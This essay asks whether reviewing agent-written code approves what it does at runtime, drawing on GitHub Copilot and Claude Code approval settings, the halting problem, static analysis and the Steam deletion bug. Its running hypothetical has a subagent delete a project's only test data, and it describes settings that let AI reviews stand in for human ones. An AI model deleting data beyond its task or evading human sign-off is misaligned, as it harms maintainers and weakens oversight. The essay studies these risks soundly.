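# Does Human Review of Agent-Written Code Count as Approval of What the Code Does When It Runs?

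## How a program written by an agent gets approved

Code review is the practice of reading a program, or a change to one, before accepting it for use. The reviewer is usually a colleague of the author, and many teams require at least one reviewer to approve each change. The author may now be an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a file editor or a web service. Once a person has accepted an agent's program, the program acts on files, online services and other people. Some of these programs also call a language model while they run, so part of what they will do appears nowhere in the text that the reviewer read. This raises the question of whether accepting the text also means approving what the program does when it runs.

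### One script in two versions

Suppose a software project has 200 open issues. An issue is an entry in the project's public tracker in which someone reports a bug, asks for a feature or just asks a question. Nobody has time to go through them all, so a maintainer of the project asks an agent to write a script that will. In version A, a language model picks one of four labels for each issue. In version B, a second agent with a shell tries to fix each issue. In outline:

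```
Version A
for each of the 200 open issues:
    answer = ask_model("Choose one: bug, feature, question, duplicate", issue text)
    if answer is one of those four words:
        put that label on the issue

Version B
for each of the 200 open issues:
    start_agent("Try to fix this issue.", issue text, tools: shell)
```

Those lines are the *source*, the text of the program as a person can read it. A *run* is one execution of the program with particular inputs (here, the issues as they stand that day) in a particular *environment*. The environment is everything else the run depends on, including files on the machine, settings, installed programs and network services. If the maintainer starts the script on Monday and again on Friday, those are two runs of the same source. Their results can differ because somebody edited an issue in between, or because the model's provider switched to a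 newer model. An *effect* is a change or disclosure that a run causes outside the program, such as a new label on issue 137, a deleted file or a sent message.

The `ask_model` step is an *LLM call*, which means the program sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. Version A uses very little of the reply. If the helper functions do what their names suggest, a run discloses the text of the issues to the model's provider and puts at most one label on each issue, and the worst outcome is 200 wrong labels.

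Version B has the same loop, but its body is a single line that starts a *subagent*, an agent that a program or another agent starts to do part of a task. The subagent makes many LLM calls and chooses each command based on what the last one printed. It may edit three files and run the tests, but it may also install a package or delete a directory that it judges to be left over from an old build. None of these commands is in the source. Programs like version B, whose main work is to start subagents and combine their results, are called *orchestration scripts*.

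People do build such things. *A harness for every task* (2026), by two Anthropic engineers, describes much the same job for queues of support requests and bug reports that have grown too long for a team to process: classify each item, compare it with what the team already tracks, then either attempt the fix or escalate to a human.

### The pull request

A person can approve a script like this through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code (a *repository*). The pull request shows the lines added and removed. Others read the change and comment on it, and if they are satisfied, someone merges it into the project's main branch.

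The Copilot cloud agent, made by the code-hosting service GitHub, can open pull requests. A user assigns it an issue, and it works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, writes its code on a separate branch and asks for a review. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents, it can push only to that branch, so it cannot push directly to the default branch. Its commits, the saved steps of the change, list Copilot as author and the human who started the task as co-author, and link to a log of the session.

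Many repositories require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the user who receives Copilot's finished work can review it, but that user's approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it too. This makes sense if the person who set the task is something like an author, since authors do not normally approve their own work. In repositories that do not require approvals, the rule does not stop a user from assigning a task, glancing at the result and merging it.

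The other reviewer may not have to be a person. GitHub also sells Copilot code review, in which a model comments on pull requests. By default these comments do not count as approvals, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, across an organisation, in a single repository or only for chosen file paths. As with a human reviewer's approval, Copilot's lapses when someone pushes new commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), so it covers only the version Copilot reviewed. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own cloud agent. It is unclear from the two announcements whether Copilot's approval can count on code that Copilot wrote. If it can, a repository could satisfy its approval rule without any person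 reading the change, although GitHub advises using these reviews to supplement human ones.

Code in a pull request can run before anyone merges it. Most projects have GitHub Actions workflows, which are automated jobs such as tests, builds and deployments that start when someone pushes code. Running the tests means executing the proposed code, often on a machine that holds passwords or access tokens. When Copilot pushes code, these jobs wait by default until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats Copilot here like an outside contributor to an open-source project, according to its March 2026 notice, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Because the wait delays test results, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip it. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to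 the repository or reach its secrets.

A pull request from Copilot can need two separate approvals, one to merge the code into the project and one to run it in the project's automated jobs. A reviewer can allow the run and still refuse the merge, and running the code first makes sense because test results help in deciding whether to merge. GitHub asks people to inspect the changes before giving either approval, especially any edits in the folder that defines the automated jobs.

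Neither approval concerns the maintainer's later run of the issue script on 200 real issues. By then the script is an ordinary file in the repository. The reviewer who accepted it saw a dozen lines of source and perhaps a test on two or three made-up issues.

### The prompt before a run

The other place for approval is the prompt that appears just before a program starts. This kind of approval is unusually easy to study in *dynamic workflows* (unrelated to GitHub Actions workflows), a feature that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has had since late May 2026. Claude, the model, writes a JavaScript orchestration script for the task, and a separate piece of software, the runtime, executes it.

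A user can request a workflow in plain words or by including the keyword "ultracode" in the request. The user can also switch on a setting of the same name, after which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task. The keyword now works only when a person types it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* notes that in earlier versions the keyword also worked from a pull request comment that another system had relayed into the conversation.

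Claude then writes the script. It opens with a header that gives a name and a description, and the body is plain JavaScript with a few special functions. `agent()` starts one subagent with a written instruction, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs several tasks at once and waits for all of them. In the documentation's sample, which is about ten lines long, one subagent lists the files in a folder, and then a separate subagent searches each file for missing login checks. The source does not fix how many subagents will start, because that depends on the list the first one returns. Version B of the issue script would be little more than a `pipeline()` call over the issues, with "Try to fix this issue" as the instruction.

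Claude Code then prompts the user for approval. In the terminal, it shows the planned phases of the work and offers the choices "Yes, run it", "View raw script" and "No". The user can open the script in their editor with a keyboard shortcut and attach a comment to their answer. For workflows that already have a name, the user can also choose not to be asked again. The desktop app shows a card with the workflow's name, its phases and a warning about cost.

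The user first sees a list of phases, which for version B might read "List issues" and "Attempt fixes". Seeing the source takes another step, so a user who goes straight to "Yes, run it" has approved a summary. Claude presumably wrote that summary as well as the script, since a script's header can list its phases by title. A reviewer on GitHub is in a stronger position because the changed lines are at least on the screen.

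Many launches involve no prompt. Whether a prompt appears depends on the session's permission mode, the setting that determines which actions Claude can take without asking. The descriptions of the modes below come from Anthropic's workflow documentation and *Choose a permission mode*.

| Permission mode | Ordinary actions by Claude | Prompt before a workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | The user approves most edits, commands and network access | Every run |
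| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder go ahead; most other changes wait for the user | Every run |
| Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place | First launch only; never while the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead | Never |
| `claude -p` and the Agent SDK | The session's permission settings apply, with no one at the keyboard | Never |

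The last row covers Claude Code as a component of other software, where a script or an application starts it. The launch still needs clearance, which comes from the application itself or from something set up beforehand, such as a permission rule.

The auto mode row matters most in practice. In current versions, Anthropic starts new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends that mode for workflows. A user who keeps the defaults therefore sees the launch prompt only once. Claude Code saves that first "Yes" in the user's settings and starts later workflows without asking, including those whose scripts Claude had not yet written when the user agreed. Claude Code also saves every run's script to a file, which the user can read or compare with an earlier one, but the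 run has usually begun by then.

The runtime executes the script in the background. The script has no direct access to files or a shell. It only coordinates subagents, which read and write files and run commands under the session's permission rules. A user who clicks "View raw script" to look for a dangerous command will therefore find one only if Claude wrote it into a subagent's instructions. Subagents generate all other commands during the run. The runtime also blocks the clock and the random-number generator inside the script, so that a relaunched run repeats the same `agent()` calls. With fixed inputs, almost all the remaining unpredictability in a workflow comes from the subagents.

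The user also gets no natural moment to step in. A run pauses by itself only when a subagent needs permission or when the user's usage allowance runs out. Anthropic advises anyone who wants to sign off between stages to make each stage a separate workflow, so a maintainer who wanted to see the labels from version A before any fixing began would have to launch the two versions separately. During a run, the user can see each subagent's instructions, recent tool calls and result in a progress view, and can press a key to stop the run. By default, up to 16 subagents work at the same time, and a single run can start up to 1,000. Version B needs 200, well above the 25 at which Claude Code displays a "Large workflow" warning, but the warning does not pause the run.

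Some of these runs are very large. Anthropic's launch post describes how Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in eleven days. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code that passed 99.8% of the existing tests. A person could have read the orchestration scripts before they ran, but the 750,000 lines were written only during the runs.

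### The question

Suppose a person reads the whole source of a program that an agent wrote and accepts it, either in a pull request or at the prompt before a run. Nobody changes the source afterwards. Someone with the right to start the program runs it for its intended purpose, and the run has some effect. In version A, for example, issue 137 gets the label "duplicate" although it duplicates nothing. In version B, the subagent working on issue 137 deletes a directory of test data that it mistook for old build files. Did the person approve that effect by accepting the source?

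## What "approval" can mean, and the argument that it covers behaviour

The question about issue 137 is hard to answer as it stands because "approval" can mean at least three things. It can mean *permission* (allowing an action), *assurance* (vouching that something is correct or safe), or *responsibility* (having to answer for an outcome, whether or not one foresaw it).

These usually come together. A maintainer who reads version A, likes it and starts it has permitted the run, has vouched for the script to some extent and will have to deal with any wrong labels. But each can also occur without the others:

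- **Permission alone.** A contributor offers to run version A on the project's issues. The maintainer replies: "Go ahead. I haven't looked at it, and you're fixing whatever it breaks." The contributor may now run the script, but the maintainer has vouched for nothing, and the two have agreed that the contributor will answer for the result.
- **Assurance alone.** An outside security consultant reads version A and reports that it can do nothing to the tracker except add labels. The consultant has no say over the tracker, so the report doesn't permit anyone to run the script. Nobody will blame the consultant for a wrong label either (though they might if the script turned out to delete issues).
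- **Responsibility alone.** The head of the project is on holiday when a colleague runs version B, and a subagent deletes the test data. The head had never heard of the script, but still has to explain the loss to contributors whose tests no longer work.

The Linux kernel's rules reflect some of these differences. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a reviewer who adds a "Reviewed-by" tag to a change states that it is worthwhile and free of known issues that would be reasons to exclude it. The reviewer believes the change is sound but does not guarantee that it will "function properly in any given situation", so the tag gives some assurance about the text and very little about any particular run. Someone who has tested the change uses a different tag, "Tested-by", which covers only the environment they tested it in.

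The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which has legal weight. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), this policy arrived with Linux 7.0, after maintainers at a 2025 meeting treated human accountability as non-negotiable. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) similarly holds the developer who clicks "Merge" accountable for what ships, even if a model wrote part of it.

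A reviewer who has to answer for code has not necessarily approved what it does, because people often have to answer for things they never allowed and should have prevented. Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that the same approval mark can mean that someone read and understood the change, that someone opened four hundred lines late in the afternoon and clicked, or that a rule merged the change with nobody looking. Voss proposes that whoever approves a change should be the person named when it fails. That would settle who is responsible, but an approval given without reading the change would still provide no assurance about the code.

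Separating the three senses makes parts of the original question easier. In version A, nobody vouched that every label would be right, and whoever ran the script will have to correct the label on issue 137. It also seems fairly clear that the labelling was permitted, since the source shows that the script will put one of four labels on each issue. In version B, nobody vouched for deleting the test data, and the maintainer probably has to answer for it. It is much less clear whether anyone permitted the deletion.

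### The argument from source to behaviour

Someone who thinks that accepting the source does permit the effects could argue as follows:

1. Accepting the source is accepting the program.
2. The source settles what the program will do.
3. A competent reviewer can tell from the source what that is.
4. What runs is what the reviewer read.
5. Whoever accepts a program knowing what it will do permits what it does.

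So a competent reviewer who accepts the source permits what the program does.

This argument works well for some programs. Suppose an agent writes a three-line script that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" from one folder. The reviewer reads it and agrees that it should run, and someone runs it unchanged. If the reviewer then complained that nobody had allowed the deletion, that would be very odd.

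There is a gap between premises 3 and 5, because premise 3 is about what a competent reviewer *can* tell, while premise 5 requires a reviewer who *knows*. A defender could fill the gap by treating reviewers who could have known as if they did know, much as people treat someone who signs a contract without reading it. That policy is reasonable in many settings, but it is an extra assumption, and it holds reviewers to a standard that gets harder to meet as programs get longer.

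Later sections test premises 2 to 5. Premises 2 and 3 depend on what anyone can work out from source code (Rice's theorem, for instance, rules out a general procedure for deciding how programs behave), on how well real reviewers read, and on what LLM calls leave undetermined. Premise 4 depends on what happens between the review and the run. Premise 5 depends on how far a permission extends, a question the law of authority has long dealt with. Premise 1 is simpler, so it comes first.

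### Is accepting the source the same as accepting the program?

A reviewer can accept a program's source into a repository without deciding that anyone should run the program. Premise 1 is therefore not trivially true, even though the source is the text of the program.

At Google, a change needs three kinds of approval before its author can commit it to the shared codebase. Another engineer checks that the code is comprehensible and does what the author claims, and marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone qualified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's style and best practices. One person often gives all three approvals, and the author can fill the last two roles if qualified. The owner may mainly want to know whether the code will be hard to maintain, and the style reviewer may have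 no opinion on whether to run it. Google reports that it values review more for keeping code understandable over time than for checking correctness.

A reviewer could therefore accept version B because it is short and clear, and mean nothing more than that.

Many organisations also decide separately whether to release a change. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes large banks that still use meetings of change advisory boards to approve changes for release to production, meaning the live systems. The payment card industry has a formal rule about this. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires organisations that handle card data to review their custom software before releasing it into production or to customers. If people do the review by hand, two further conditions apply:

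- Someone other than the author, with knowledge of code review and secure coding, must review the change.
- Management must review and approve the change before release. Someone counts as management here if the organisation has formally made them accountable for release control and they are neither the author nor the reviewer.

The standard has included code review since its first version, according to *Code Reviews and compliance*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP. The wording above comes from version 4.0.1, which was still in use in July 2026, when Malone (2026) announced new guidance on it in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. The Council had just finished collecting comments on that version.

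Under this rule, a human reviewer's acceptance is necessary for release but not sufficient. The standard also accepts automated reviews, to which the two extra conditions don't apply. An organisation that replaced its human reviewers with a model would avoid this requirement for a second sign-off, though a separate requirement still aims to have every change tracked and authorised.

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that in many teams, merging a change also deploys it. DORA's *streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how organisations deliver software, recommends something close to this. Colleagues review each change when it enters the codebase, with automated tests as support, and that review serves as the approval. One of DORA's suggested measures is the share of changes that reach production without any further manual approval. Someone who merges in such a team knows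 that the code is about to go live, so they can't plausibly say afterwards that they approved only its style. The same would apply if the issue script came with a nightly schedule, because merging it would then start the runs. In Claude Code, the user's choice is labelled "Yes, run it".

This reply seems right. Whether premise 1 holds depends on what acceptance triggers and whether the person accepting knows that. It holds for the launch prompt and for merges that deploy automatically. It fails when the maintainer merges the issue script as an ordinary file, because nothing happens until somebody starts the script, and the permission to run it comes from that later decision. But the harder problems remain even if the reviewer agreed that the program should run, so we can grant premise 1 from here on.

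### Three views of what the reviewer permits

Suppose, then, that the reviewer accepted the program for running. There are three main positions on what this permits:

- The *broad view*: it permits whatever the program does when someone runs it as intended.
- The *limited view*: it permits only effects that the source settles, or that stay within limits the reviewer could see.
- The *separate view*: it permits no effects by itself, and consequential effects need their own check.

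They come apart on cases like these:

| Effect | Broad view | Limited view | Separate view |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Version A wrongly labels issue 137 "duplicate" | Permitted | Permitted, since the source allows any of four labels | Not permitted by the review, but probably too minor to need its own check |
| Version B deletes test data from the project's only copy | Permitted | Not permitted | Needs its own check |
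| Version B, changed so that subagents work in disposable copies, deletes the test data in one copy | Permitted | Permitted | Probably too minor to need its own check |

Supporters of the broad view can start by comparing a script with an agent that works through 200 issues without one. That agent decides turn by turn what to do next, and the user sees a stream of requests. In a workflow, the script holds the loop and the branching, and Anthropic presents this as a plan that people can read and rerun. A reviewer can read version A twice, show it to a colleague and confirm that the last issue gets the same treatment as the first. The reviewer would learn less about the whole from 200 separate prompts, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the last one.

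Those who think approval covers behaviour can also point to ordinary software. Someone who merges a new discount rule for an online shop doesn't foresee every price it will produce. If some customers pay too little, people call it a bug and fix it, and nobody says the software lacked permission to set prices. If permission required foreseeing every effect, hardly any program would have had it, yet merging has long counted as a go-ahead. GitHub describes the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". The PCI Security Standards Council lists checking the application's behaviour among the good practices for code review, so it evidently expects reviewers to think about more than the text. DORA found no evidence that formal approval from outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes, but did find that it slowed delivery, which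 leads to larger and riskier releases. On this view, another layer of permission would slow work considerably and might not make anything safer.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. GitHub's contract is about ownership, which means responsibility rather than permission. DORA's 2019 finding predates programs that start agents, and it compares ways of approving a *change* rather than comparing source review with checking effects during a run. The online shop is the better argument, but its mistake was in the source, where a more careful reader could have found it. Version B's source doesn't contain the command that deletes the test data.

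Supporters of the limited view can accept the shop example and say that it works because the reviewer could read the discount rule in the source. On their view, a reviewer who overlooks a delete command in the source has still permitted the deletion. Approval can also cover LLM calls if the source limits what the model can choose. The reviewer of version A saw every label available to the model, but version B's source sets no such limits.

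The person who writes the script can respond by adding limits that a reviewer can see. For triage jobs like the issue script, Anthropic recommends a pattern called quarantine, in which agents that read untrusted public content are barred from high-privilege actions, which other agents take instead. Issues in a public tracker are untrusted because anyone can write one. The limited view also fits how experienced programmers divide their attention. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends mostly on its "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks. A script that can do only a little damage therefore needs less study before someone lets it run.

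It is hard to decide what counts as a limit. Under the instruction "Try to fix this issue", the subagent is supposed to stick to one issue, but nothing enforces this. If instructions count, a subagent that edits three files to fix issue 137 has stayed within what the reviewer permitted, and one that deletes unrelated test data has not. If only enforced limits count, the reviewer of version B seems to have permitted nothing that the subagents do, not even the fixes the script was meant to produce.

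The case for treating approval of code as separate from approval of its effects does not depend on language models. Suppose a reviewer reads, understands and accepts a line in a fixed script that deletes a folder called "build-old". On Monday the folder holds leftovers, but by Friday somebody has moved the only copy of the test data there. The source determined that the folder would be deleted, but whether the deletion was acceptable depended on what the folder held when the script ran, which was not yet settled at the time of the review. On this view, a consequential effect should be checked just before it happens, when the relevant facts are available. Reviewing the source still provides assurance and a reason to start the program.

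Many developers already work this way with agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, reports that 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions.

Claude Code works partly this way too, since the session's permission rules still apply to subagents after the user approves a workflow. According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode also does not count the instructions that a script passes to a subagent as a request from the user. If a subagent of version B tries to delete a directory, the classifier does not treat "Try to fix this issue" as the user's request, even if the user read those words and clicked "Yes, run it".

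Supporters of the separate view still have to say which effects are consequential. If they say most are, the user again faces a stream of prompts, unless something other than a person does the checking.

### What practitioners write about review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of programmers' opinions on the subject. It shows what people expect from review, though it doesn't cover permission directly. The researchers gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled passages in the sample and attached a verbatim quotation to each label. The researchers then turned the labels into a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships, for example that a heavier review load leads to shallower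 reviews.

Their central claim is that review is the control point that determines how a coding agent affects software, and that the result depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. This claim is mostly about assurance, even though it sounds like support for the broad view, because the outcomes they discuss are things like code quality, security, maintainability and review speed.

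GitHub holds that whoever merges the code is responsible for it, however little of it they read, but the quoted practitioners don't all agree. One writes, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Another wants human sign-off only for "material changes", with automated validation for routine ones, which is closer to the limited and separate views. The study can't show how common each opinion is among programmers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners' writing of this kind over-represents vocal early adopters and includes vendors' advocacy, and that language models may have written some of it. They present the theory as a proposal for others to test.

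They also found that, in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. By contrast, the analytics company Faros AI reported that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Osmani cites this figure with a warning that the company sells into this market. The two sources cover different populations, so both could be right.

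In the public GitHub data, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work.

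## What source code settles before it runs

Premise 2, that the source settles what the program will do, is most plausible for programs without LLM calls, because an ordinary program given the same inputs in the same environment nearly always does the same thing. But a reviewer usually has only the source, which by itself settles only conditional facts, for example that a script will delete a certain folder if a certain setting is on. Whether the setting is on depends on the machine where the script runs. Even when the source does settle what a program will do, working it out can be hard or impossible.

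### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. If a function `halts(p, x)` always gave the right answer, someone could write a program that takes the text of any program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes but stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, this program would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so `halts` can't exist.

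Rice (1953) proved a much broader result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Applied to programs, it means that no general procedure can decide a property of what programs compute unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as whether the word "delete" occurs in a file, which anyone can check.

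For file deletion there is a direct argument. Take any program P and any input X, and write this script:

```
simulate P on X, with no access to real files
delete "notes.txt"
```

If P halts on X, the script deletes the file. If P runs forever, the script never reaches its second line. A procedure that could determine whether any given script will ever delete a file would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. P could be as simple as a ten-line search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers. A reviewer who wanted to know whether `notes.txt` was safe would then have to settle the conjecture.

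This is an objection to premise 3, that a competent reviewer can tell what the program will do. It doesn't affect premise 2, since P either halts on X or doesn't, and the source settles which. It rules out only a single method that works for every program, which no reviewer needs, so reviewers may still know what they are approving. The three-line script that deletes ".tmp" files from one folder is easy to understand, and so are many longer programs.

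A reviewer can also reject code, and being unable to follow it is an ordinary reason to do so. For example, a reviewer can refuse to merge a script that simulates an unexplained program before deleting a file. System designers can help by removing dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Code's orchestration scripts no direct access to files.

A tool can prove that some programs never delete anything, as long as it may give up on others. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a post by makers of the C analyser Frama-C, answers the usual objection by pointing out that an analyser does not have to decide the halting problem. It does need the whole program, which is a problem when a program loads some of its parts only while running.

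### Which mistakes an analysis may make

*Static analysis* means working out what a program can do from its source, without running it. Since no analyser can be right about every program, its makers have to choose which mistakes to allow. Take this script:

```
1  folder = read_setting("build_folder")
2  if folder is empty:
3      print("No build folder set")
4  else:
5      delete everything in (folder + "/")
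```

On Linux, "/" on its own is the top-level directory, which contains every other file and folder. If line 5 ever ran with an empty folder name, it would delete every file that the user has the right to delete. That can't happen here, because of the check in line 2. Now consider what three analysers might report:

- One warns about every deletion whose target comes from outside the script. It warns about line 5, which is a false alarm.
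- One assumes that people always fill in their settings, so it never warns about empty ones. It is right about this script, but it would stay just as silent if someone removed the check and the danger became real.
- One keeps track of the branches. It notes that line 5 runs only when the folder name is not empty, so it stays silent about this script and warns about the version without the check.

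An analysis is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an effect, no run has that effect. It is *complete* if every effect it warns about happens in some run. The analyser that warns about every such deletion is sound but not complete, and the one that trusts the settings is complete but not sound. The analyser that tracks branches gets both versions of this script right, but by Rice's theorem it must give a wrong answer, or no answer, on some other program. The terms can be confusing because they swap meanings when the tool's job is to find bugs. A sound verifier is a complete bug finder, as Smaragdakis, a program analysis researcher, notes in his lecture slides.

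For someone deciding what to permit, soundness matters more than avoiding false alarms. A maintainer who wants to say "this script can't delete anything outside its folder" needs an analysis that never misses such a deletion, while a false alarm only takes some time to check.

The alternative is *dynamic analysis*, which means running the program and observing what it does. *Understanding Program Dynamics*, a 2003 announcement of a Dagstuhl research seminar, makes the usual distinction that static analysis deduces what can happen in all possible runs, while dynamic analysis observes facts about runs that took place. Artho and Biere add in *Combined Static and Dynamic Analysis* that static analysis is usually faster but less precise. If the maintainer runs the five-line script ten times on a laptop with the setting filled in, they learn what happened in those ten runs, but not what would happen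 on a colleague's machine where the setting is empty. Testing the issue script on two or three made-up issues has the same weakness.

### The environment: how Steam deleted users' files

In January 2015 a user called keyvin reported that Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing games, had deleted every file he owned on his Linux computer. He had moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a link in its old place, according to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024). Steam failed to start, crashed and tried to reinstall itself. In a report quoted in bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015), he wrote that he had also lost the files on the external drive that held his backups, but that most of the important ones were online.

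The cause was in a shell script that anyone with Steam could open and read. These are the lines that matter:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# (several hundred lines omitted)
# Scary!
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The top line finds the folder that contains the script. `$0` is the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` is that path without the last slash and whatever follows it. `cd` enters the resulting folder. If that works, `echo $PWD` prints the folder's full path, which the script stores in STEAMROOT. The bottom line then deletes everything in that folder to make room for a fresh copy of Steam.

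*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes what happens when this fails. Running the script as `/opt/steam/update.sh` correctly sets STEAMROOT to `/opt/steam`. But if someone runs it from inside its own folder as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to cut at, so `cd` tries to enter a folder called "update.sh", fails, and leaves STEAMROOT empty. The last line then amounts to `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user has the right to delete, on every connected drive.

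GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) pointed out the comment "Scary!" in the script. Whoever wrote the comment seems to have seen that the line was dangerous, but it was much harder to say when the line would do damage. bit-tech blamed a missing data directory, which is not quite the explanation that Lazarek and colleagues give. Even with the full source of its own script, Valve could not at first find an environment in which the bug appeared. It said that it had received "only a handful" of reports and had not managed to reproduce the problem, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*, but it added extra checks anyway.

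The source shows that an empty STEAMROOT leads to disaster, which is why people rightly called this a bug rather than bad luck. Defenders of premise 2 can therefore say that the source settled the matter. But it settled only what would happen if STEAMROOT were empty. Whether it was empty depended on where the user kept the folder and how the script started.

The case is also awkward for the limited view, under which a reviewer who overlooks a delete command in the source has still permitted the deletion. The delete command here was in plain sight, yet it would be strange to say that whoever reviewed it had permitted Steam to erase a customer's backups. Supporters of the limited view would probably reply that the deletion appeared to be limited to Steam's own folder and that the script went beyond that limit. That seems right to most readers of the code, but nothing in the script enforced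 the limit.

### Could a tool have caught it?

ShellCheck, the most widely used tool for checking shell scripts, looks for suspicious patterns in the text and is neither sound nor complete in the terms above. In 2015 it gave no relevant warning about the Steam script. Its makers later added a pattern for this case, but Lazarek and colleagues found that the current version still warns after someone adds a check for an empty STEAMROOT. It also misses the original bug if the final slash moves from the `rm` line to the line that sets the variable, even though the script still does the same thing.

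The paper's own tool, SaSh, simulates the script with unknown values in place of real ones. At the `cd` command it follows both outcomes, success and failure, and on the failure branch it records that STEAMROOT is empty. At `rm`, it uses a hand-written description of what the command does to determine that the target is `/*`. A solver then confirms that this branch is possible. SaSh finds the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

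SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs that the researchers collected from 61 real shell scripts, and it gave no false alarms about these bugs once they were fixed. ShellCheck gave at least one relevant warning for 42 of the 116. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes. This is encouraging for anyone who defends premise 3, because it shows that a good tool can extract far more from a script's source than a quick reading does.

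SaSh missed a bug in a script that installs the Debian operating system into a folder that the user names. With one option, the script prints a list of packages and then deletes that folder. The deletion is a bug only because the user wanted just the list. Scripts often delete folders that users name, usually on purpose, so SaSh doesn't warn about it. A reviewer can see from the source code that the script deletes the folder, but not whether the user wants it to.

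SaSh is also unsound by design. According to the SaSh paper, "almost any script admits a dangerous execution in some pathological environment", so a tool that reported every possible danger would warn about nearly every script. SaSh instead assumes that commands succeed unless the script handles their failure, and that commands it has no description of do nothing. A script can therefore be unsafe even if SaSh gives no warnings.

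The repaired Steam script, for example, is still not quite safe. It checks for an empty STEAMROOT, which Lazarek and colleagues call an obviously safe fix that prevents the disaster in every environment. But if someone puts the script in the top-level directory and starts it from there as `./update.sh`, STEAMROOT is "/", which isn't empty, so the check passes and the script deletes everything. Hardly anyone would do this, but a claim about every environment has to cover it, and experts who had studied these few lines closely overlooked it.

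*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, uses a better fix, in which the script works out the folder's real location and deletes only if that location is not "/". It also shows a version with one character missing, which changes "is not" to "is", so that the script can delete only when the target is the whole disk.

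### Code that a program builds while it runs

Many programming languages let a running program execute text as code. In JavaScript, the function for this is `eval`. If a script contains the line `eval(text)`, and `text` comes from a website, the reviewer can see that the script will execute code but can't see what that code will be.

In *The Eval that Men Do*, Richards, Hammer and colleagues measured how common `eval` was on websites. In March 2011 they loaded the 10,000 most popular sites in a modified browser that recorded every use of `eval`, and used the top 100 by hand for a few minutes each. `eval` ran on 82% of the top 100 and on about half of the 10,000. Altogether they recorded 550,358 calls. On the search site ask.com, an advertiser's script loaded further scripts, which loaded still more, so someone reading the page's own source would not have seen them.

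Most of these calls were routine, however. Many only read data that a server had sent in a standard format, or looked up a value by name. In the manual sessions, about three quarters of the strings fell into categories where simpler features of the language could usually replace `eval`. Only 1.4% of the places where the researchers saw `eval` used received strings from more than one category. A reviewer who knew the program could often have predicted what kind of code would run.

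Later work built on this regularity. In *Remedying the Eval that Men Do*, Jensen, Jonsson and Møller automatically rewrote many common uses of `eval`, which made sound analysis possible again. *Eval begone!*, the sequel to *The Eval that Men Do*, describes how to remove `eval` semi-automatically. But Richards and colleagues, who had hoped to show that other features could replace `eval`, concluded that their data did not support this. Over half of the top 100 sites used `eval` at least once for something that fitted none of their categories.

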